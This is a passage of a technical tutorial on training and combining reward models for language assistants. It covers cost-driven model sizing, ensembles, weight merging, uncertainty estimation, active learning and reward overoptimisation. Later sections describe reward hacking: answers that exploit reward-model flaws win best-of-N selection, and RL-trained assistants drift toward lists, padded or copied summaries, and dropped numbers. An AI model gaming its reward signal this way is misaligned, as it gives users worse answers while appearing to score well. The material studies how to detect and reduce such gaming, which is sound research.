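Among the Qwen3 models, spending the extra $280 per million requests raises average accuracy by 4.1 points. A 70-billion-parameter model would take 5.6 seconds of GPU time per request and cost about $3,100 per million requests. Its weights alone would take up 140 GB, more than many GPUs can hold.

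How much scoring adds to the total computation depends on the size of the assistant. If the assistant has 70 billion parameters, writing the 16 answers takes about 700 trillion operations, and scoring them adds 4% with the smaller reward model or 18% with the larger. The smaller model would save enough computation to write about two more answers per prompt, but choosing from 18 answers instead of 16 is unlikely to make up for less accurate scores. If the assistant has only four billion parameters, scoring with the eight-billion-parameter reward model takes about three times as much computation as writing the answers, so the smaller model looks much more attractive.

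### Choosing a size from a small pilot

A pilot on the team's own data is a better guide than these published rates. Training a four-billion-parameter model for one epoch on 20,000 pairs of this length takes roughly 40 minutes at the speed assumed above, so the computation will usually cost far less than the labels.

1. Work out the largest model the service can afford to run, from its request volume and the delay that users will accept.
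2. Pick one family and take three sizes up to that limit, all from the same stage of post-training.
3. Hold out enough test pairs, split by prompt. If two models disagree on 10% of pairs, 2,000 test pairs measure the gap to within about 1.4 points and 5,000 to within 0.9.
4. Train each size on half of the training pairs and on all of them. Try the same number of learning rates at each size, and choose among them on separate validation pairs.
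5. Repeat the best runs with new random seeds.
6. Compare the gain from the next size up with the gain from doubling the data, and then compare what each would cost.

Suppose a pilot gives these (invented) accuracies:

| Training pairs | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 65.5% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| 20,000 | 67.0% | 69.0% | 70.4% |

Moving from four to eight billion parameters adds 1.4 points and raises the cost of scoring by $178 per million requests. Doubling the data added two points to the four-billion model, so another 20,000 pairs might add slightly less, provided they are as clean as the first 20,000. At 50 cents a label, they would cost $10,000 once. The larger model becomes the more expensive choice after about 56 million requests. A service with a million requests a day reaches that total in eight weeks and should probably buy the labels. A research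 group that needs to score 100,000 prompts should use the larger model, since it would add only about $18 to the cost.

A team that can't afford to include a size in the pilot has to extrapolate to it, and should do so by only one or two doublings. In the Qwen3 ladder, the gain per doubling fell by almost half between the first step and the last, so a straight line fitted to the small sizes would have overestimated the gains at larger ones.

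## Combining several classifiers to improve accuracy and estimate uncertainty

A team can train several reward models and combine their scores instead of training one larger model. Such an ensemble may rank answers more accurately than its members do individually. The members' disagreement also roughly indicates how far to trust the combined score.

### Why averaging can help

Suppose three classifiers each order 70% of pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

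0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

Five independent classifiers, each 70% accurate, would reach 83.7% by majority vote. Real classifiers do much worse because they share errors, having usually learned from the same pairs and often started from the same backbone. Even if their true errors were independent, wrong test labels would correlate their measured errors. If 84% of the labels are right, as the agreement rate for InstructGPT implies, a measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 79%. A majority vote of three such classifiers with independent true errors would have a true accuracy of 89% but a measured accuracy of only 76.5%, because each wrong label counts against every classifier that ordered the pair correctly.

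To see what shared errors do to an average, imagine training one member many times, each time on a new sample of preference pairs and with a new random seed. Its score for a given answer would vary around some average with variance s². Let r be the correlation between two members' deviations from that average. The sum of K members' scores then has variance Ks² + K(K − 1)rs², and dividing by K² gives the variance of their mean:

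s²(r + (1 − r)/K).

With r = 0.8 and K = 5, the variance of the ensemble's average is s²(0.8 + 0.04), or 84% of a single member's variance. Even with infinitely many members, 80% would remain. Averaging two members with a correlation of 0.5 leaves only 75%, so two fairly different models reduce the variance more than any number of very similar ones.

The effect on accuracy is smaller still. If the better answer in a pair leads by 0.5 on average over the imagined training runs, and the lead is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single model orders the pair correctly 69% of the time. Averaging five members with r = 0.8 reduces the standard deviation to √0.84, or 0.92, which raises accuracy on this pair to 71%. Five independent members would reach 87%.

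Averaging doesn't correct an error that the members share. If the worse answer scores 0.5 higher on average, perhaps because it is longer, averaging the same five members lowers the chance of ranking the two answers correctly from 31% to 29%.

### Ways to get different members

The table gives rough costs for five members on a backbone with eight billion parameters, stored in 16-bit numbers:

| Source of difference | Training | Memory for weights | Backbone passes per answer |
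|---|---|---|---|
| New fine-tuning seeds | Five full runs | 80 GB | 5 |
| Resampled data | Five full runs, each on fewer distinct pairs | 80 GB | 5 |
| Different backbones | Five full runs, each with its own tuning | About 80 GB | 5 |
| Separate adapters | Five adapter runs | 16.4 GB | 5 |
| Several heads on one frozen backbone | One pass over the data, then five small networks | 16 GB | 1 |
| Dropout at test time | One run | 16 GB | 5, or 1 if only the final vector gets dropout |

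A new seed changes only the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the scoring head, while resampling also changes which pairs each ensemble member trains on. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave each pair a weight of 2 or 0 for each member, with equal probability. Each member therefore trained on a random subset of about half the pairs, which makes the members more different but probably also less accurate.

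Classifiers built on different backbones should share the fewest errors, because their pretraining differed too. They may also have complementary strengths. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen backbone was better at maths and a Llama backbone at safety. Using several model families takes more engineering work, since each has its own tokenizer, chat template and best learning rate.

Adapters save memory but not scoring time. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 on all the main matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million parameters, or 0.5% of the backbone, but the whole backbone still has to run once for each adapter. Several heads on one backbone need only one run because they all use the same vector h, but no head can recover information that h lacks. For example, if h doesn't encode a wrong minus sign in a proof, none of the heads can detect the error.

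A single model can imitate an ensemble if dropout is deliberately left on at test time, which is normally a mistake. The program scores the same answer several times and treats the results as scores from different ensemble members. Because these scores all come from one training run, they are likely to share any mistake the model learned in it.

### Averaging the members' weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average each weight across the members to produce one model, which avoids the extra computation of scoring answers with every member. They derive every member from the same pretrained language model and give each the same scoring head, which they first train with the backbone frozen. They then fine-tune each member separately, with a different data order, slightly different learning rates and dropout rates, and starting points from different moments in the supervised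 fine-tuning run.

It is surprising that this works at all, since averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces nonsense. Members that share pretraining stay close together during fine-tuning. Over such short distances the score is nearly a linear function of the weights, so with φ₁ and φ₂ for the two sets of weights,

r(½φ₁ + ½φ₂) ≈ ½r(φ₁) + ½r(φ₂).

The merged model therefore gives nearly the same scores as an ordinary ensemble, for the cost of one pass.

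Ramé and colleagues tested this with small PaLM models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, which a larger PaLM model had relabelled. The test set had 92,000 pairs of summaries from language models that hadn't written any of the training summaries. Merging two members raised accuracy by less than one point, and all the results fell between about 75.8% and 76.5%. The gain was largest when the members began from different fine-tuning checkpoints, smaller when they differed only in data order, and smallest when they were two checkpoints from a single run.

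Merging had a clearer advantage when the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels. The merged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble of the same two members, and it did better on summaries from new sources. A simplified two-layer network suggests why. If a share p of training runs learn a particular feature, averaging the members' scores makes the feature's contribution proportional to p. Averaging their weights makes it proportional to p², because the feature is diluted once in each layer. A useful feature that 90% of runs learn then contributes 81 times as much as a quirk that 10% learn, compared with 9 times as much in an ensemble.

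An assistant trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model merged from six classifiers beat one trained with the best of the six alone in 79.4% of comparisons. This effect is far larger than the accuracy gain would suggest, but the same language model judged the comparisons and labelled the training pairs.

Merging can't combine a Llama model with a Qwen model, and it leaves no separate scores for measuring disagreement. Ramé and colleagues expect it to keep any bias that all the members share, such as a preference for long summaries.

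Merging adapters takes extra care because LoRA stores each change to the backbone as a product of two matrices, B × A. With single numbers in place of matrices, a member with B = A = 1 and a member with B = A = −1 both make a change of 1, but averaging the factors separately gives 0 × 0 = 0. Multiplying out each member's change before averaging avoids this problem.

### Combining the scores

If the ensemble members stay separate, the team has to choose how to combine their scores, which should first be put on the same scale. A constant offset in a member's scores doesn't affect how answers to the same prompt are ranked, but a difference in spread can. A member whose scores are spread three times as widely as the others' counts three times as much in the average. To correct for this, the team can divide each member's scores by a constant fitted on validation pairs, as for calibration.

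The team can then average the score differences, average the probabilities or take a vote. These rules can disagree. In both cases below, one member strongly prefers A and two prefer B:

| Members' score differences, A minus B | Average difference | Average probability that A is better | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, −0.6, −0.6 | 0.6: A wins | 55%: A wins | 1 of 3: B wins |
| 4.0, −1.5, −1.5 | 0.33: A wins | 45%: B wins | 1 of 3: B wins |

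Voting discards the size of each difference. If the differences are averaged instead, a single member with an extreme score can outweigh the rest. Averaging probabilities lies in between, because a probability can't exceed 100%. In the second case, raising the first member's difference from 4 to 40 would barely change the average probability.

Averaging differences is still the best default when there are more than two answers, because it always gives a consistent ranking. Suppose three members rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so voting produces a cycle. Averaging probabilities produces the same cycle, with 53% for each preference. The average scores are all equal, so averaging differences correctly gives a three-way tie.

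The Bradley-Terry loss is convex (its curve bends upwards), so the loss of the averaged score difference is never higher than the members' average loss. The same is true for averaged probabilities. Neither method is guaranteed to beat the best member, and accuracy can fall below the members' average. A weak member can make the ensemble worse, so it is worth checking on validation pairs that each member improves the result.

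### Gains in practice and the Kaggle contest

The best-known contest in preference prediction took place in 2024 on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, offered $100,000 in prizes and released 55,000 conversations with users' votes. Entrants had to predict which of two answers a user would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. The organisers ranked entries by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so a good score required accurate probabilities as well as the right order.

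The winning entry combined several models in training but ran only one at the end. Golubev, a competitor, reports in *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions* that the winner split the data into five folds and trained a model with about 70 billion parameters for each. The winner then distilled these large models into five versions of Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, by training it to reproduce their probabilities. A target such as "60% A, 25% B, 15% tie" contains more information than the single vote "A". Finally, the winner averaged the LoRA layers of the five versions to make one model.

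Other teams combined different backbones. The third-place code, rbiswasfc's *lmsys-arena*, trains both Llama and Gemma models. Another entry, *This Repo is for Kaggle*, combined Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

But a team could do nearly as well with one backbone. Li's *LMSYS* describes a single Gemma 2 9B classifier that read both answers at once and came fourth out of 1,849 teams. Li averaged its predictions over both orders of the answers, which is the usual remedy for order effects in joint encoding and a kind of ensemble that needs no second model.

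None of these write-ups gives the score with and without combining, so they don't show how much the ensembles contributed. A contest also rewards any improvement, however small and however much computation it takes. Ramé and colleagues' gain of less than one point from two members is a better guide to the accuracy gain a team can expect, although it comes from one task with machine-made labels.

### An ensemble or one larger model

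An ensemble of five models with 1.7 billion parameters each costs about as much to run as one model with eight billion. At the prices assumed in the previous section, scoring 16 answers for a million requests costs $380 with the five small models and $356 with the large one. Among the Qwen3 models from Skywork-Reward-V2, the eight-billion-parameter model averaged 4.1 points more than the one with 1.7 billion, so the ensemble would have to gain that much over a single small model to match the large one.

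Gleave and Irving' results allow a similar comparison at smaller sizes. They trained single reward models from the Gopher family on OpenAI's summary comparisons, with five seeds per size:

| Parameters | Accuracy on Reddit summaries | Accuracy on news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 60.7% ± 2.1 | 58.7% ± 3.6 |
| 417 million | 61.8% ± 3.0 | 61.4% ± 5.0 |
| 1.35 billion | 64.8% ± 1.6 | 65.9% ± 3.3 |

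Running three of the middle models takes slightly less compute than running one of the largest, which is more accurate than a single middle model by 3.0 points on Reddit posts and 4.5 on news. If the three models' errors were fully independent, a vote among them would reach 67% on Reddit posts and beat the largest model. A gain of only one or two points from voting would not be enough. The result therefore depends on how correlated their errors are. There is some reason to expect averaging to help more here than in WARM, because the interval for the middle model implies that the accuracy of single runs varied with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so the seeds made a real difference.

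On balance, the larger model looks like the better choice at these sizes, though the choice is closer at the top of the range. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, Malik and colleagues' models gained only 1.1 to 1.3 points per doubling, not much more than a two-member ensemble might gain.

Merging the weights of several classifiers produces one model, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single classifier. A team that has tried several learning rates already has several fine-tuned models from one backbone. Averaging the weights of the best ones takes a few minutes, and the team can check on validation pairs whether it helped. Including every run is a mistake. Ramé and colleagues found that going from six members to ten didn't raise the best result in reinforcement learning, which they suspect is because the extra four were less accurate.

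### What disagreement can show

A predicted probability of 50% can arise either because people are split between the answers (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has learned too little about similar answers (epistemic uncertainty). More training pairs reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

A single Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish a toss-up between two answers from a choice that the training data doesn't determine, but an ensemble might. If three members each give a probability of 50%, they all predict a toss-up. If they give 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is the same, but the training data evidently doesn't determine which answer is better.

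Estimating uncertainty from disagreement between classifiers only works if they disagree when they lack information. Classifiers with the same backbone and training data may all confidently make the same wrong guess. The scores must also be centred, because otherwise the classifiers' arbitrary offsets would look like disagreement.

### RewardUQ: four methods compared

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four common ways of estimating a reward model's epistemic uncertainty (the "UQ" stands for uncertainty quantification). Each method produces a score r and an uncertainty u for every answer:

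- **Twenty heads on a frozen backbone.** Each head is a small network with two layers of 128 units. One extra term in the loss keeps each head near its own random starting weights, so that the heads stay different, and another centres the scores. The mean of the 20 scores gives r and their standard deviation gives u.
- **Eight LoRA adapters.** Each has rank 16 and its own linear head. The mean and standard deviation again give r and u.
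- **Twenty dropout masks.** The researchers train a language model with DPO and use the change in an answer's log-probability as its score. They apply dropout just before the output layer.
- **A Bayesian linear head.** This keeps one set of head weights but estimates how precisely the training pairs determine them.

For the Bayesian head, the uncertainty is u = √(hᵀH⁻¹h), where h is the answer's vector. The matrix H adds up how much the chosen and rejected answers' vectors differed in each direction over all training pairs, plus a small constant. If there is only one feature and it differed by 1 in 100 training pairs, H is about 100, and an answer with h = 1 has an uncertainty of about 1/√100 = 0.1. If it differed by 1 in only four pairs, the uncertainty is about 0.5. Computing u takes one pass through the backbone and one matrix multiplication.

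The study turns r and u into an interval, r ± βu, where β sets the width. It counts a prediction as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, each plus or minus 0.5. The intervals run from 0.7 to 1.7 and from −0.1 to 0.9, so they overlap and the prediction isn't confident. The probability that A is better is 69%, with a lower bound of σ(0.7 − 0.9) = 45% and an upper bound of σ(1.7 + 0.1) = 86%. These bounds may be too wide for an ensemble, because a member that scores A too high may also score B too high, and the two errors then cancel in the difference.

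To compare methods, the researchers combined accuracy and confidence into one ranking score. Let w be the accuracy, CT the share of pairs that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. Then

score = CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw).

They used α = 0.2. At α = 0, the score depends only on how often right and wrong predictions are confident, and at α = 1 it is simply CT − CF. The choice can change the winner, as these invented results show:

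| | Wide intervals | Narrow intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Confident and correct | 50% | 70% |
| Confident and wrong | 5% | 12% |
| Ranking score at α = 0 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Ranking score at α = 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ranking score at α = 1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

A team that most wants to avoid confident mistakes might prefer the model with wide intervals, which loses at α = 0.2.

The study also measures the expected calibration error of the probabilities and a corresponding error for the bounds, which counts only how far observed frequencies fall outside them. Bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error, so a low bound error means little unless many predictions are also confident.

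The researchers tuned every method on UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 training pairs, and tested it on RewardBench. They repeated the training with about 77,000 Skywork pairs and 273,000 Tulu pairs. The backbones were ordinary Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. They used the adapters and dropout only on backbones with up to four billion parameters because of the compute these methods required.

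The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the 20 heads beat it when the training data was UltraFeedback. Both methods with a frozen backbone did much better on Skywork models than on ordinary Qwen3 models. On ordinary Qwen3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the backbone. *RewardUQ* concludes that model size and initialisation have the largest effects, and that most earlier work could have benefited from starting with a model already trained for reward modelling.

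This is useful advice, but "initialisation" here includes the Skywork models' earlier training on 26 million preference pairs, more than 300 times as many as the Skywork pairs in this study. It's therefore unsurprising that a simple head on such a backbone does well.

Larger models got higher ranking scores, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As size increased, the share of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose.

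Calibration differed little between methods. The calibration error generally stayed below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04, although the bound error rose sharply for the 20 heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The selection rule required a calibration error of at most 0.05 on UltraFeedback's validation pairs, so an error of 0.10 on RewardBench would mean the estimates are noticeably worse on new data, where a team needs them most. The study didn't test whether better uncertainty estimates improve an assistant or reduce the number of labels needed.

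*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) argues that ensembles require too much computation during reinforcement learning, and instead trains one model to predict several quantiles of an answer's reward. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 when the prediction is one point too low and 0.1 when it is one point too high, so the prediction settles where 90% of rewards lie below it. A low and a high quantile form an interval, and the method adjusts its width on held-out data until it covers the desired share of rewards. The coverage guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the held-out ones. The width also reflects all the variation in the rewards, so a wide interval may mean that raters disagree rather than that the model lacks data.

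### Choosing which pairs people should label

Human labels are expensive, so a team would like to label the pairs that would improve the model most. Choosing pairs this way is called active learning, and pairs on which the ensemble members disagree are natural candidates. To choose the best of 16 pairs, five members with eight billion parameters each must score 32 answers. For texts of 500 tokens, this takes about six seconds of GPU time, which costs less than half a cent at $2 an hour. A label can cost 50 cents, so even a small saving in labels would pay for the scoring.

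Gleave and Irving tested the idea on OpenAI's summary comparisons. Their program repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random from a pool of about 93,000 and revealed the human label for one of them, up to 4,096 labels in all. They compared four ways of choosing the pair:

- at random
- the pair whose predicted probability was closest to 50%
- the pair with the highest predicted reward according to one randomly chosen member
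- the pair with the largest variance between the members' probabilities

In tests with five seeds each, no method did significantly better than random choice. The researchers suspect that the rule that picks probabilities near 50% wasted labels on pairs about which people disagree. The variance rule should avoid such pairs, so its failure needs another explanation.

To find one, they trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as the annotator, so they knew the "true" probability for every pair and could measure each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the training data made no significant difference. The average predictions were well calibrated, so an ensemble can give good probabilities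 overall even when its members' disagreement is a poor guide to its errors.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Christiano and colleagues had found that a similar method helped in about three-quarters of their robotics and Atari tasks, but they trained their networks from scratch, and such networks can differ more from one another. Extrapolating from their results, Gleave and Irving suggest that thousands of members might be enough, or that developers could pretrain several smaller language models instead of one large one.

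This was a single, fairly narrow task with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and random choice may be easier to beat in a varied dataset. *RewardUQ* cites more recent work suggesting that uncertainty estimates can reduce labelling costs, often using small heads or Bayesian methods instead of full ensembles. The paper's own finding about initialisation gives some reason for optimism, since today's backbones are far better than those of 2022.

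A team can test the method at low cost on pairs it has already labelled. It hides the labels, has the program select a few thousand pairs, trains on those, and compares the result with training on the same number of random pairs, using several seeds for each. The held-out pairs must still come from a random sample, because pairs with high disagreement are harder than average and a test set made of them would understate the accuracy users will get.

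## Using an ensemble when answers are selected by score

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both favour answers with high scores. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a wider search finds more of both kinds. Averaging the scores of several models adds only a little accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers, but it may help more here, because an answer that one model badly overrates may get an ordinary score from the others.

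### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of any score is then quality and half is error. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of 2.50 but an average quality of only 1.25. With 1,000 answers, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The reward model is the same in both cases and its errors average zero over all answers, but choosing the highest score favors answers with large positive errors.

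Quality still rises with N in this example. A wide search becomes harmful when a few answers have much larger errors than the rest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, so that it scores 8 although its quality is −1:

| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.21 |
| 128 | 12% | 1.49 |
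| 1,000 | 63% | 0.21 |

Held-out accuracy would hardly reveal this flaw, because only about one pair in 500 would contain such an answer.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in robot control, too, the top-scoring candidate is more often overrated as N grows. Choosing randomly among 75 candidates, with higher odds for higher scores, helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error.

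### The 2022 scaling laws

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take an enormous number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised an assistant's answers against each one and tracked the gold score.

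They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from the original assistant's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d for its square root, the gain in gold score was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

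The coefficient α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The table uses invented coefficients for a stronger and a weaker reward model:

| n | d | Gain with α = 1, β = 0.2 | Gain with α = 1, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
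| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With the stronger model, best-of-16 gets about 80% of the largest possible gain and is still far from the peak. With the weaker model, the gain peaks at about 12 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models reached higher gold scores, and their coefficients changed smoothly with size. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially. A larger assistant gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

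The usual penalty for diverging from the starting assistant worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO. The study used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

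### How much more data helps

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and didn't produce a clean formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one using newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and they trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and, for each reward model, found the N that gave the highest average gold score.

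The gain at this peak grew roughly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the returns from more data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. When M grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises by only 40%.

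Aouad and colleagues also derive this shape from a simple model in which quality is normally distributed with standard deviation s. They prove that the gain can't exceed

s√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt. A small K limits the gain when the search is narrow, and a small M limits it when the search is wide. The useful N therefore depends on how much preference data the reward model had.

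The pattern also held, though slightly less closely, when noise changed a third of the labels. The study didn't include human labels. It also didn't include reinforcement learning, but it tested an idealised version that gives higher-scoring answers more weight.

### Mean, minimum and penalised scores

An ensemble is another way to reduce the scoring errors that lead to worse answers being selected. In the normally distributed example above, averaging the scores of five members with independent errors would raise the average quality of the answer selected from 16 from 1.25 to 1.61. If the members' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average quality would rise only to 1.30.

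The mean is not the only way to combine the scores. Two more cautious rules lower an answer's score when the members disagree. With k members and scores r₁ to rₖ, the three rules are:

- **Mean:** (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the k scores
- **Penalised score:** mean − λ × variance, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean and λ sets the strength of the penalty

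Suppose three members score two answers, and λ is 0.5:

| | Members' scores | Mean | Variance | Minimum | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0, 2.2, 0.3 | 1.50 | 0.727 | 0.3 | 1.14 |
| Answer B | 1.2, 1.3, 1.1 | 1.20 | 0.007 | 1.1 | 1.20 |

Ranking by the mean selects A, while ranking by the minimum or the penalised score selects B. B is the right choice if A exploits a flaw that the third member lacks. But if the third member has scored a good, unusual answer too low, the minimum and the penalised score reject the better answer. The three scores aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

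The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. In this example, B wins when λ is above 0.42. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances, so B would win when λ is above 0.21. A value of λ from one project may therefore be far too strong or too weak in another. Taking the minimum doesn't require choosing λ, but the minimum tends to fall as the ensemble grows, because a larger ensemble is more likely to include a very low score.

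### Why the scores must be centred

The Bradley-Terry loss lets each member add any constant to all its scores for a prompt. Suppose the third member's constant for this prompt is higher by two. Its scores become 2.3 for A and 3.1 for B, so it still prefers B by 0.8, but the results change:

| | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 | 2.17 | 2.0 | 2.16 |
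| Answer B | 1.2, 1.3, 3.1 | 1.87 | 1.2 | 1.49 |

A's mean is still 0.3 higher than B's, because the constant raises both averages equally. The minimum and the penalised score now rank A first instead of B, even though the difference between the two answers' scores is unchanged for every member. Until the members share a zero point for each prompt, these two rules partly measure arbitrary constants.

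One remedy is to add a centring term to the training loss. In best-of-N selection, a team can also take each member's average score over all the candidates for a prompt and subtract it from that member's scores. This needs a fair number of candidates, because with only two, each member's centred scores are a number and its negative. Subtracting one overall average per member isn't enough, because the constant added to a member's scores differs from prompt to prompt.

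### Coste and colleagues: small models and noisy labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the three rules in a setup like Gao and colleagues'. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the assistant 1.4 billion, and the reward models 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data and differing only in their fine-tuning seeds. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

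The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With the 44-million-parameter models, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single model's without label noise, and about 75% higher with it. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean score still led to overoptimisation, while selecting by the minimum or the penalised score did not.

Those percentages overstate the improvement a user would see. With noisy labels, the answers chosen by the three ensemble rules beat a single model's choice on only about 58% of prompts when scored by the gold model. Few services generate close to 12,500 answers, and an ensemble's advantage should be smaller at N = 16 because a smaller sample contains fewer badly overrated answers.

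In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. With label noise and 44-million-parameter models, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the assistant trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalised score.

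Ensembles of four or five usually did about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. They still helped with larger reward models or more data. Validation loss was a poor guide to which single models would overoptimise. In one group of five, the model with the highest loss didn't overoptimise at all, while some with lower losses did.

An ensemble doesn't add knowledge that all its members lack. For example, Coste and colleagues print several answers to a question about the closest airport to Seattle. The answers from the two cautious rules name the right airport but variously give its distance as 10.7, 23.7, 43 or 70 miles.

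### Eisenstein and colleagues: different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and tested a kind of diversity that takes more compute. They pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each model five times. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task and let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model.

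On held-out pairs, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At three billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. When one model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Other models from the same pretraining run scored them 2.63 on average, and models from other runs 2.35, so models with the same pretraining partly shared its tendency to overrate those answers.

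The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the starting assistant, according to a larger T5 reward model:

| Three-billion-parameter reward models | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
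| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The mean did best here. The cautious rules came out slightly ahead only with smaller reward models on the summaries.

Reinforcement learning pushed the scores much further, and ensembles of the smallest models didn't prevent overoptimisation. With the weakest KL penalty, the evaluator's score for summaries fell to −1.78 with a single model, −1.31 with the mean over fine-tuning seeds and −0.82 with the mean over pretraining seeds. With a penalty ten times as strong, all three were between −0.40 and −0.36.

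The researchers also read the trained assistants' answers and looked for odd habits. They found several that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

- In dialogue, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became very short and left out numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong.

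The training data only slightly favoured long summaries and copying, but reinforcement learning greatly amplified both. The ensemble members all extrapolated in the same direction, so measuring their disagreement didn't identify these answers.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Both studies found that ensembles beat single models. They differ over whether any overoptimisation remains, probably mainly because of the labels. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the errors had no pattern that the members could all learn. Human labels have patterns, such as a preference for longer answers, and every member trained on them is likely to learn these. A gold model can also share the small models' biases. If it also gives longer answers higher scores, its score won't fall as the answers get longer.

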